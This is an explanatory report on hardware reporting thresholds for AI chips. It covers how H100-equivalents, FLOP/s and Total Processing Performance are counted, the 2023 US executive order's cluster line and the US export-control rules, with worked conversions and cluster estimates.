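# Reporting thresholds for AI hardware and the H100-equivalent as a unit of computing capacity

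## What a hardware reporting threshold measures

A hardware reporting threshold is the computing capacity above which anyone holding AI hardware must declare it to an authority. The hardware consists of specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models, and its capacity is the speed at which it can calculate. A 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. A draft treaty sets a far lower one of 16 H100-equivalents, the capacity of sixteen H100s. The H100 is an AI chip that the American company NVIDIA introduced in 2022, and analysts now measure other chips against it.

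Counting chips is simple up to a point, but converting the count into computing capacity is harder because an H100 has several official speeds and rarely runs at any of them.

### Speed and total work

An AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters. To train or run the model, a computer has to multiply and add these numbers an enormous number of times, and most of these calculations do not depend on one another. An AI chip does very many of them at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Engineers express a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single multiplication or addition. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, which keeps statistics on the field, lists NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips (the H100 is a Hopper), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among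 the leading designs.

Large models need many chips working on one task. Eight H100s typically share a server, where fast links connect them, and a slower network joins the servers into a cluster. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) use "cluster" for any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. They add that in practice the parts are usually together in a large data centre, because communicating over distance reduces efficiency.

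A cluster's capacity is its speed, measured in operations per second, whereas training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single A100, the H100's predecessor, which performs 312 trillion operations per second and so completes 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. This total is easy to confuse with the threshold in the US order, which is 10^20 operations per second. One A100 can complete 10^20 operations in less than four days, but performing that many every second would take about 320,000 A100s.

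Four quantities link capacity to training compute:

total operations = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that the chips reach on average over the run. It stays below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days at half of each chip's peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the run performs roughly 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

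The European Commission (2025) prescribes no single method in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, but the annex gives this formula and applies it to a real language model that took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. At 50% utilisation, the Commission calculates a total of 6.5 × 10^23 operations. This total does not indicate the size of the cluster, since 370 chips running for 1,000 hours and 3,700 chips running for 100 hours give the same answer, though the second cluster has ten times the capacity. For many language models, the Commission also accepts an estimate that requires no hardware data: six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data.

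A capacity figure sets an upper limit on how much computation the hardware can do. Even at 100% utilisation, 1,000 H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers can perform no more than about 3.1 × 10^25 operations in a year.

### Number formats and the several speeds of an H100

The figure of 989 trillion applies to 16-bit numbers. A bit is a single 0 or 1, so a 16-bit format can represent up to 65,536 values, an 8-bit format 256 and a 4-bit format 16. Most of these formats divide their bits between a sign, the number's digits and an exponent that sets its scale. The H100 supports two 8-bit formats. One uses four bits for the exponent and three for the digits. The other uses five and two, so it covers a wider range of sizes with less precision.

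Neural networks still work well with a good deal of rounding, which makes narrower number formats attractive. Halving a number's width halves the storage and the traffic between memory and processor, and lets chip designers fit more multiplying circuits into the same area. Epoch AI gives the rough rule that halving the width doubles a chip's peak throughput, and NVIDIA (2022) claims that doubling for the H100's 8-bit mode. NVIDIA also describes software that switches between 8 and 16 bits from one layer of a model to the next. A run that mixes formats this way has a peak between the two. Over the past decade, common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little room for them to shrink further.

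A second doubling comes from sparsity. If a developer arranges a model so that a fixed share of its parameters are zeros in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in half the time. The dense rate is the chip's speed when it processes every number, including the zeros, while the sparse rate counts the skipped work as done. Manufacturers tend to advertise the sparse rate. NVIDIA's product page for the H100 lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and the company explains only in a footnote on its data sheet that the speeds are half as high without sparsity.

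| H100 (SXM version), trillion operations per second | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit numbers | 989 | 1,979 |
| 8-bit numbers | 1,979 | 3,958 |

The owner of 1,000 H100s could therefore report about 1, 2 or 4 × 10^18 operations per second and quote the manufacturer correctly each time. A threshold that omits the number format, or does not specify dense or sparse operations, is ambiguous by up to a factor of four for this chip alone. Comparisons in H100-equivalents need to specify these details and the version of the chip. The table uses the SXM version, which plugs into a dedicated server board and is the usual reference. NVIDIA also sells the H100 as a standard expansion card, whose dense 16-bit rate is about 757 trillion operations per second, nearly a quarter lower.

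Number formats also matter for rules on training compute. The Commission says providers should count all operations equally, whatever their precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one even though it is less precise. US export controls instead use a measure called Total Processing Performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip's usefulness also depends on its memory. The H100 has 80 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the fast memory that must hold a model while the chip runs it. This is enough for at most 40 billion parameters at 16 bits each, or 80 billion at 8 bits. The chip can read this memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading all of it once takes about 24 milliseconds. A model that fills the memory and writes text for a single user usually needs one such read for every token, which limits it to about 40 tokens per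 second however fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators get around this limit by serving many users with each read, but memory bandwidth remains a constraint that a figure in FLOP/s does not include.

### Why a regulator would count hardware

Sastry and colleagues argue for governing computing power because chips, unlike data, algorithms and finished models, are hard to copy and easier to keep track of. Large installations are detectable because they fill big buildings and draw a great deal of electricity. Governments can also deny someone access to chips in a way that they cannot with ideas. Computing power is easy to measure, and very few firms supply the chips.

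Epoch AI reports that one company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. By the end of 2025 the five largest designers had shipped some 20 million AI chips, few enough that registering each one is at least conceivable. The chips are also expensive. An H100 cost about $34,000 at its release, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the hardware cost of Colossus, the most powerful AI cluster as of March 2025, at $7 billion. It puts the cluster's power demand at about 300 megawatts, as much as that of 250,000 households. Larger sites have since overtaken Colossus.

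All this makes a strong case for counting very large clusters, but the case weakens as the threshold falls. Sixteen H100s fit into two servers, cost a little over half a million dollars at the release price and draw about 11 kilowatts. Satellite images and electricity bills won't reveal a cluster that small. Even with so few manufacturers, it is also much harder to know who has the chips than how many exist. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total.

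Sastry and colleagues want regulators to leave small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They also warn that reporting can expose commercial secrets and that some dangerous models, especially narrow ones, need little computing power. A hardware threshold set at almost any level would miss those models.

Still, an authority can count chips before anyone has planned a model. The better-known legal thresholds apply to training compute instead. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the text of the EU AI Act as it stood in July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities". California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, uses 10^26 and includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the total, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial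 Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary. Because these thresholds apply to individual models, they track capability more closely than a chip count can. Heim and Koessler defend them as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny. However, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's research centre, finds that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer systems do more of their computing when they answer a question. A hardware threshold covers chips used for training and for answering questions because, as Heim and Koessler note, it concerns mere possession of the infrastructure. It can also help enforce training-compute thresholds, since Erben and colleagues list monitoring large clusters among the ways to discover undeclared training runs.

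A hardware threshold can be set far below the capacity needed to reach a training-compute threshold in a practical time. At 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in a little over three weeks, 1,000 reach it in under eight months, and 16 would need about forty years. A hardware threshold of 16 H100s therefore covers many holders who could not come near the European threshold with their own chips. Its proponents have to justify it on other grounds, such as what the same chips could do in combination with others or how much less compute a capable model may need in future.

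### Four choices in every hardware threshold

Anyone drafting a hardware reporting rule must decide what unit to use, what amount triggers reporting, which chips to count together, and who must report.

The unit may be operations per second, a weighted measure such as Total Processing Performance, or H100-equivalents. Each requires a decision about number formats and sparsity, and each omits some aspects of performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an index of its research, reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by a measure that includes memory and communication between chips, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Plain operations per second may be good enough for a regulator concerned about training, but they are a poorer guide to how many AI agents a data centre can run.

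A lower threshold covers more hardware but places a reporting burden on more holders. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. At that pace, a fixed threshold that takes 1,000 new chips to cross today would take only about 100 of the chips that are new in five years, so the rule would cover more and smaller holders without being amended. That is a reason to raise the threshold over time. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a developer reach a given capability with less hardware. Heim and Koessler describe the same two pressures on training-compute thresholds and conclude that it is not obvious which way to adjust them.

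A hardware threshold also depends on what counts as a cluster. Sastry and colleagues define it broadly as anything one can view as a single system. That works well enough in a research paper, but an inspector needs a test that gives consistent results, such as whether the chips are in one building or whether the network between them exceeds a certain speed. If the test is too strict, owners have a reason to split their hardware into groups that each stay below the threshold, and if it is too loose, it may add together machines that could never usefully share a task.

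The duty to report could fall on different companies, since one may own the chips, another may run the building, and a third may rent the capacity by the hour. The owner knows how many chips there are, and the tenant knows what they are used for. The mechanisms that Sastry and colleagues discuss include reports from cloud providers and developers, and an international registry of AI chips, which would begin with the chips and identify who holds them. If only owners must report, a developer that rents from five providers may have the use of a very large capacity without ever filing a report.

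## The 2023 US order and its line of 10^20 operations per second

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it covered how federal agencies should deal with AI, but one clause created the first reporting rule for computing clusters. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text in the Federal Register, directs the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a large cluster to report its existence, location and total computing capacity.

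### The cluster clause

The order left the exact definition of a large cluster to the Secretary, who was to update it regularly. Until the Secretary defined it, the term covered any set of machines that were in a single data centre, were connected by network links of over 100 gigabits per second, and had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI. The connections could be "transitive", meaning that if machine A connects to B and B connects to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even without a cable between them. If only direct links had counted, the definition would have covered almost nothing, because no server in a large cluster has a direct link to all the others.

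The order also required developers to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. It does not explain the choice of 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but at 50% utilisation a cluster exactly at that line reaches 10^26 operations in about 23 days. The cluster threshold therefore covered hardware that could produce a reportable model in less than a month. Smaller clusters could also produce one, but more slowly. At the same utilisation, 25,000 H100s calculating with 16-bit numbers would need about three months, and they fall below the line however one counts their operations.

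The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for the national defence. On 26 January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful models. A firm that owned a large cluster but only rented it out may never have received the survey. The act keeps the answers confidential, so the public does not know how many clusters the companies declared.

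### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024, BIS proposed replacing the single survey with an ongoing reporting requirement. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024) keeps the 10^20 figure but changes much of the rest of the definition.

| | Executive order (2023) | Proposed rule (2024) |
|---|---|---|
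| Capacity, operations per second | 10^20 | More than 10^20 |
| Location | One data centre | No condition |
| Network link | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Sparse rate | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| One multiplication plus one addition | Not mentioned | Two operations |
| Number format | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Dropping the single-site condition would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings, while requiring a faster link would have excluded some that the order covered. California's legislature was considering a bill, SB 1047, with a similar change. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, the bill copied the order's capacity and link speed but left out the single-data-centre condition.

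The note on multiplication and addition requires companies to count them as two operations. AI chips multiply two numbers and add a third to the result in one step, so a company that counted steps instead could have halved its declared capacity. Manufacturers already count two operations, so the note only made the usual convention binding.

The BIS reporting duty covered US citizens and permanent residents, individuals located in the United States, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. The definition does not require the cluster itself to be in the United States, so an American company's cluster in the Gulf would apparently have counted.

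Anyone who was acquiring a cluster above the line, or planned to within six months, would have had to email BIS by the next quarterly date (the 15th of January, April, July or October). So BIS would have learned of some clusters before they were running. It would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, with 14 days to complete a deficient reply and seven days to clarify one. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

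The proposal's weak point is its list of questions, which covers training activities, the protection of a model's parameters, the results of safety tests and other safety matters. The list omits a cluster's location and computing power, which the order told the department to collect. BIS could still have asked for them because the list was a minimum, but the proposal is mainly a rule about models, even though a large cluster can also trigger it. Little on the list would have applied to a firm that rented out chips and trained no models.

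BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and that respondents would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the new survey. It called the information "extremely sensitive" and invited comments on how to store it, how often companies should report, and the thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, responded with *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for* (Chaudhry, 2024), which asks for broader quarterly reports and a registry of chips to track large collections of hardware. A registry would at least have covered firms that own chips but don't train models.

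### 101,000 H100s or 50,500

Neither text specifies a number format. The definitions in the Federal Register cover any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers or integers of any bit width. The trade publication DatacenterDynamics noted in its coverage of the order that companies could not tell which precision the government expected them to use. The table converts the threshold of 10^20 operations per second into a number of H100s at three of the chip's official rates.

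| Rate counted | Trillion operations per second per H100 | H100s needed for 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense | 989 | 101,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 | 50,500 |
| 8-bit, sparse | 3,958 | 25,300 |

At the H100's release price, the gap between the first two rows is worth about $1.7 billion in chips.

The order's phrase "theoretical maximum" favours the sparse rate, which is the fastest on the data sheet. But the order also specifies capacity "for training AI", and the sparse rate is hard to defend on that basis because developers usually impose the necessary pattern of zeros after training, to make the finished model cheaper to run. That leaves the dense rates for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers. The H100 can train models with 8-bit numbers, and a theoretical maximum depends on what hardware can do, not on how its owner uses it. The order's wording therefore supports the 8-bit figure of 50,500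 H100s. A company could still have argued in good faith for the 16-bit figure of 101,000, because 16 bits was the normal format for training when Biden signed the order. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes only a partial move to 8 bits between 2019 and 2025.

The proposed rule explicitly excludes the sparse rate, which rules out the bottom row of the table. It otherwise repeats the order's language, again without specifying a number format, so it also points to 50,500. The case for 101,000 was somewhat weaker by September 2024, because BIS had reviewed the definition and corrected two other ambiguities about counting but kept the phrase "theoretical maximum".

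If the line refers to the fastest format in which a chip can train a model, fewer chips are needed to reach it whenever a faster, narrower format becomes usable for training. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at roughly twice their 8-bit rate. Once developers can train with 4-bit numbers, a Blackwell cluster about half as large would reach the line without any change to the rule. The order could have prevented this by naming one format.

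### Which clusters crossed the line

The ambiguity affected the largest clusters of the time. xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis started up in September 2024 with 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's cluster table, which holds the data behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, lists it at 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits and 2.0 × 10^20 at 8 bits. Colossus was therefore about 1% below the line if the line applies to 16-bit operations, and at almost twice the line if it applies to 8-bit operations.

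Meta's cluster of the same nominal size, in operation by the end of October 2024, is harder to classify. Epoch AI lists it at 100,000 H100s but quotes a press report that it would be "a little bigger". About 1,100 extra chips would have put it over the line at 16 bits as well.

Among existing clusters, only one in the table clearly passes 10^20 at 16 bits. It is Colossus again, after xAI had doubled it to 200,000 chips. Epoch AI dates the expansion to February 2025, with some evidence for the previous December. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so on the 16-bit reading it may have lapsed before any known cluster in operation had crossed its line. (Clusters under development also had to be reported, and xAI was certainly developing one.)

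At 8 bits, the table also includes the original Colossus, Meta's cluster, a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, that serves OpenAI, and an Oracle cluster of 65,536 H200s, a close relative of the H100. The last two are doubtful, because Epoch AI describes the Goodyear entry as almost entirely inference and rumour, and notes that Oracle may only have been advertising what it could build. Other clusters probably crossed the line unnoticed. On its *GPU Clusters* page, Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers 10–20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. It has since replaced the dataset with a database of sites.

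Newer data make it much clearer that the largest installations exceed the order's line. In mid-2026 Epoch AI published capacity estimates for several dozen data centres, in H100-equivalents at the dense 8-bit rate. The line is 50,500 in that unit, and about 30 sites were above it by the end of May 2026. About 20 were above 101,000, so they would also exceed the line at 16 bits if their chips, like the H100, run half as fast in that format. The largest, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second, which is fifteen times the figure in the order.

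These are sites, however, and a site may hold several clusters or part of one. Epoch AI estimates most capacities from a site's electrical supply and the efficiency of the chips its owner usually buys. It expects a typical estimate to be within a factor of 1.5 of the true value four times out of five, so a site listed at 60,000 could be above or below the line. Several of the 30 sites are in Asia, including one owned by Alibaba, and a US rule would not have covered all of them.

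By November 2026 the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at 7% of its capacity. Epoch AI had projected that Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100-equivalents from July. If it has reached that, the Huawei site has around 77,000, which is enough to exceed the order's line of 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision.

### A fixed figure in a growing industry

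Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The estimate is based on ten record-holders, and it ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold when Epoch AI varied the data within their margins of error. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds a somewhat slower doubling time of nine months for 2019 to 2025. Its extrapolation to 2030 gives a leading cluster of 2 × 10^22 operations per second at 16 bits, which would be 200 times the order's line.

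As chips improve, it also takes a smaller installation to reach a fixed threshold. In Epoch AI's cluster table, 100,000 H100s need about 143 megawatts. The same capacity takes 40,000 of NVIDIA's newer GB200 chips and about 96 megawatts, and counting operations at 8 bits halves both figures. Microsoft's planned site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI (2026) tracks, is due to have 2,263 megawatts for its computing hardware in 2028. By then, a cluster at the order's line, which would have been among the industry's largest in 2023, will be equivalent to a small fraction of that one campus.

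If the line is meant to pick out the few most powerful clusters in the world, 10^20 was out of date within three years. The burden on industry is a weaker reason to raise it. Nine companies own all but two of the roughly 30 sites above the line, and nine is still within the range of zero to 15 companies that BIS gave in 2024. Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first, so its count probably misses smaller owners, but the number of companies that would have to report has clearly grown far more slowly than the record for computing capacity.

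If the aim is to find hardware that can train a model with 10^26 operations within a month, the threshold of 10^20 operations per second is as suitable now as it was in 2023, because a cluster at that threshold still needs 23 days. A regulator with that aim would change the cluster threshold only when it changed the model threshold.

The order allowed either course because it required the Secretary to keep the technical conditions up to date. In its only published proposal, BIS changed the link speed but kept the threshold at 10^20 operations per second.

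### After the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in an online archive of AI policy, lists the order as defunct. The proposed rule was still a draft in November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, and the department appears never to have finalized it. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the data but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later administration could try to revive the survey under that statute.

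The best-known AI laws of late 2026, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, set thresholds for training compute. Under them, a company that owns 200,000 chips and only rents them out does not have to declare them. California came closer to requiring this with SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and its successor, SB 53, has no cluster threshold. A duty to report AI hardware may still exist in another country's law or, in some form, in the energy and planning rules for data centres.

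The public learns about large clusters mainly from company announcements and from outsiders who study satellite images and building permits. By September 2026, Epoch AI had covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in this way, across 86 sites.

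## Total Processing Performance in US export controls

On 25 October 2023, five days before Biden signed the executive order, the Commerce Department published a definition of computing capacity that resolves most of the ambiguities in the order's threshold. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), restricts exports of AI chips to China and some other countries, and measures the chips by their Total Processing Performance (TPP). BIS devised TPP for single chips but has since summed it across shipments, companies and countries, so it is now the closest thing in US law to a standard unit of AI computing capacity.

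### The formula

BIS defines the unit as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (one multiplication plus one addition), in trillions per second. Multiplying by 2 normally gives the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, which counts each step as two operations. The bit length is that of the wider of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together. Only rates for dense computation count.

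The H100's two dense rates give almost the same answer:

- 16-bit numbers: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824
- 8-bit numbers: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The small difference comes from rounding on the data sheet. A thousand H100s therefore have about 15.8 million TPP whichever format their owner uses in the calculation, whereas the order's wording allowed figures that differed by a factor of two or more.

The two results agree because multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed a chip gains by using narrower numbers. BIS gives the example of a TPP of 4,800, which a chip can reach with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

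An earlier US regulatory measure of computer speed overrated machines that worked on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the measure that replaced it removed this inflation by counting only double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. That suited the scientific supercomputers of the time, but it would be a poor way to rate an AI chip, which does most of its useful work at 16 bits or fewer. TPP counts the short formats but gives them less weight.

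A chip's TPP can vary more between number formats than the H100's does. Suppose a chip performs 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits. Its TPP would be 3,200 based on the 16-bit rate and 4,800 based on the 8-bit rate. BIS takes the highest value and calculates it from the fastest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. A designer therefore can't get under the limit by adding a slow 16-bit mode to a chip that is fast at 8 bits. But TPP may overstate what such a chip can do for a developer who needs 16-bit numbers.

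The weighting also assumes that one 16-bit operation is worth exactly two 8-bit operations. This ratio reflects what the hardware can deliver, not how useful the operations are. If developers learn to train a model equally well with 8-bit numbers, an H100 can do their work in about half the time, but its TPP stays at 15,800. Because TPP depends only on the hardware, it remains stable when training methods change, but it misses the resulting gain in useful capacity.

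### The limit on a single chip

The main limit is a TPP of 4,800, or about 30% of an H100. BIS introduced this threshold in October 2022, but it then applied only to chips that also had fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, which it could sell in China. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed condition. According to the National Law Review (2023), a chip is now controlled if it exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new one for "performance density".

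Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic silicon in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of it and so a density of about 19. The rule combines the two measures in four conditions, and meeting any one of them is enough:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter controls | 4,800 or more | Any |
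| Stricter controls | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lighter controls | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lighter controls | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Without the density test, a manufacturer could cut an H100 into four smaller chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,950 and pass under the main limit, and a buyer could link them up again. But each quarter would have the same density as the whole, so the second condition catches it. A chip with a TPP just below 4,800 escapes every condition only if its density is under 1.6, which would take about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, nearly four times as much as the H100 has. For most practical purposes, then, the unrestricted range ends at 2,400. (Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt below 4,800, which protects most of the trade in gaming hardware.)

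None of this limits quantity. A Chinese company could buy as many chips as it liked, provided that each met the test.

### Allowances for countries and companies

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added up TPP on a large scale for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to export the most restricted chips anywhere in the world. Eighteen allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, had a broad exemption. China and other countries under a US arms embargo could expect a refusal. Most other countries received an allowance. BIS would normally approve exports up to that limit and would refuse any beyond it.

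The rule states its amounts in TPP. The last column of the table converts them at 15,824 per H100.

| Provision | TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same, at most, after an agreement with Washington | 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Buyer's total in an allied country at which the seller must file a certificate | 253 million | 16,000 |
| Allowance per buyer per year without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
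| Shipment under that allowance that the seller must report in advance | 3.2 million | 200 |

The amounts look arbitrary in TPP, but nearly all are round numbers in H100s, which suggests that the drafters started from chip counts and converted them to TPP. The basic country allowance is within 2% of the executive order's threshold, if that threshold is taken to refer to 8-bit operations. Companies that wanted more could seek approval for particular data centres if they met security guidelines.

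The last three rows are close to being hardware reporting thresholds, and the lowest, at 200 H100s, is a tiny fraction of the order's threshold. Sellers would have reported chips on their way to a buyer, while the order covered any hardware a company already possessed. The rule also required sellers using a separate exemption, for certain chips bound for China and other embargoed countries, to state the chips' memory bandwidth and the aggregate TPP of any cluster they would join.

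BIS anticipated some obvious ways of splitting an order. The annual allowance belonged to the buyer's ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries had to share it, and shipments from all sellers counted towards it. But each unrelated company had its own allowance. BIS would have calculated a country's total from the chips it licensed, so purchases under the annual exemption apparently did not count towards that total.

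The totals also depended on the limits for single chips, because only chips in the stricter category counted. A country that had used up its allowance could still have bought any number of weaker chips without adding to its official total, however much computing they did together.

The allowances had little practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. Parts of the rule remain in the regulations. CustomsMobile's online copy of the regulations, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still includes an instruction for applicants to calculate TPP separately for each country that has an allocation.

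### The H20 and memory bandwidth

After the 2023 rule blocked sales of the H800 to China, NVIDIA designed the H20 for that market. The H20 reportedly performs 148 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is about 2,370. It has the same die area as an H100, which makes its performance density about 2.9. Both figures are just under the thresholds that would have restricted it, which were 2,400 for TPP and 3.2 for performance density.

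NVIDIA cut the H20's arithmetic speed to 15% of the H100's but gave it faster memory. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. This memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed when a chip generates text for a single user. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) reported in 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference (running a finished model), which is almost exactly its lead in memory bandwidth. The advantage should shrink or reverse when an operator serves many users at once.

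IFP argues that the controls dated from a time when inference mattered less. Developers now use inference to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Newer models also use a lot of inference to reason before they answer. A chip that is slow at conventional training may therefore still help a company develop a leading model.

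ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. IFP calls this over six times the size of Colossus, which then had about 200,000 chips, and that is correct by chip count. However, the orders total about 3.1 billion TPP, slightly less than 200,000 H100s, while their total memory bandwidth is nearly eight times that of 200,000 H100s. Each of these comparisons could be a defensible measure of how much computing power China was about to gain, depending on what the buyers meant to do with the chips.

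Existing law could still block some H20 exports. A separate rule forbids exporting many chips, including weaker ones, for use in a Chinese "supercomputer", which the regulations define by its speed with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers and its physical volume. IFP calculated that the buyers would have needed about 500 data centres, each with fewer than 2,700 H20s, to avoid meeting that definition. It thought this unlikely because AI companies benefit greatly from putting their chips in one place, and it cited evidence that Tencent had already built a larger cluster.

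The government reached a similar conclusion. In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, because buyers might use the chip in a supercomputer. The requirement also covered any other NVIDIA chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth was now a ground for restricting an AI chip, but the government had set this out in a letter to NVIDIA and not yet in a published rule. The administration changed course that summer and began to license H20 sales.

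IFP had proposed two more permanent solutions. BIS could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with fast memory that already needs an export licence when sold alone, or it could add memory bandwidth as a general test alongside TPP and performance density. The first option would have been simpler because the definitions already existed, while the second would have let BIS adjust the limit as the technology changed.

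### A threshold that follows Chinese technology

On 25 August, while H20 sales were resuming, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), made a more ambitious proposal in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He asked Lutnick to stop basing limits on the best American chips and adopt a "rolling technical threshold" that would allow sales only of chips no more than slightly better than the best that China could produce at commercial scale. The intelligence agencies would assess Chinese production once a year, and BIS would then set the threshold in terms of TPP, performance density, link speed and memory bandwidth.

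Moolenaar argues that a modest advantage is enough to keep Chinese firms buying American hardware, and that a larger one would mainly help Chinese AI developers compete with American ones. He also argues that rules for single chips are insufficient without a limit on the total, and warns of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". He therefore suggests limiting China's aggregate computing capacity, including chips it makes itself, to 10% of that of the United States. BIS would consider how much each licence application would add to the Chinese total. The same technical threshold would apply to chips that Chinese customers rent through American cloud companies.

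The second half of this proposal addresses a real weakness, as the H20 order shows, but BIS would have to decide what to do when the four measures disagree. IFP puts Huawei's 910C, the leading Chinese chip, at about 60% of the H100's speed at inference, which is half the H20's speed. But the 910C has the higher TPP. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), uses figures that imply a TPP of about 12,000 for the 910C, five times the H20's. BIS would probably have to refuse the H20 if a chip had to stay close to Chinese technology on every measure, but it could approve the H20 and much faster chips if TPP were the only measure.

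The total would be even harder to establish. CNAS averaged two forecasts of Huawei's 2026 chip production in China, one of 300,000 and the other of 700,000. Smuggled chips add more uncertainty. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a 10% cap would have ruled out any further sales unless the United States had 20 million. Moolenaar compares 200,000 Huawei chips with 14 million American ones without converting either number into computing capacity.

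One objection to the policy is that chip companies would struggle to plan around a limit that depends on an annual intelligence assessment, since they choose their designs years ahead. The limit would also rise whenever Huawei improved, so the United States would respond to Chinese progress by selling China better chips. And the policy may not keep Chinese buyers dependent, because their government also decides what they buy. CNAS thinks Beijing may be keeping the option to cut off American imports once domestic producers can replace them.

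### The January 2026 rule

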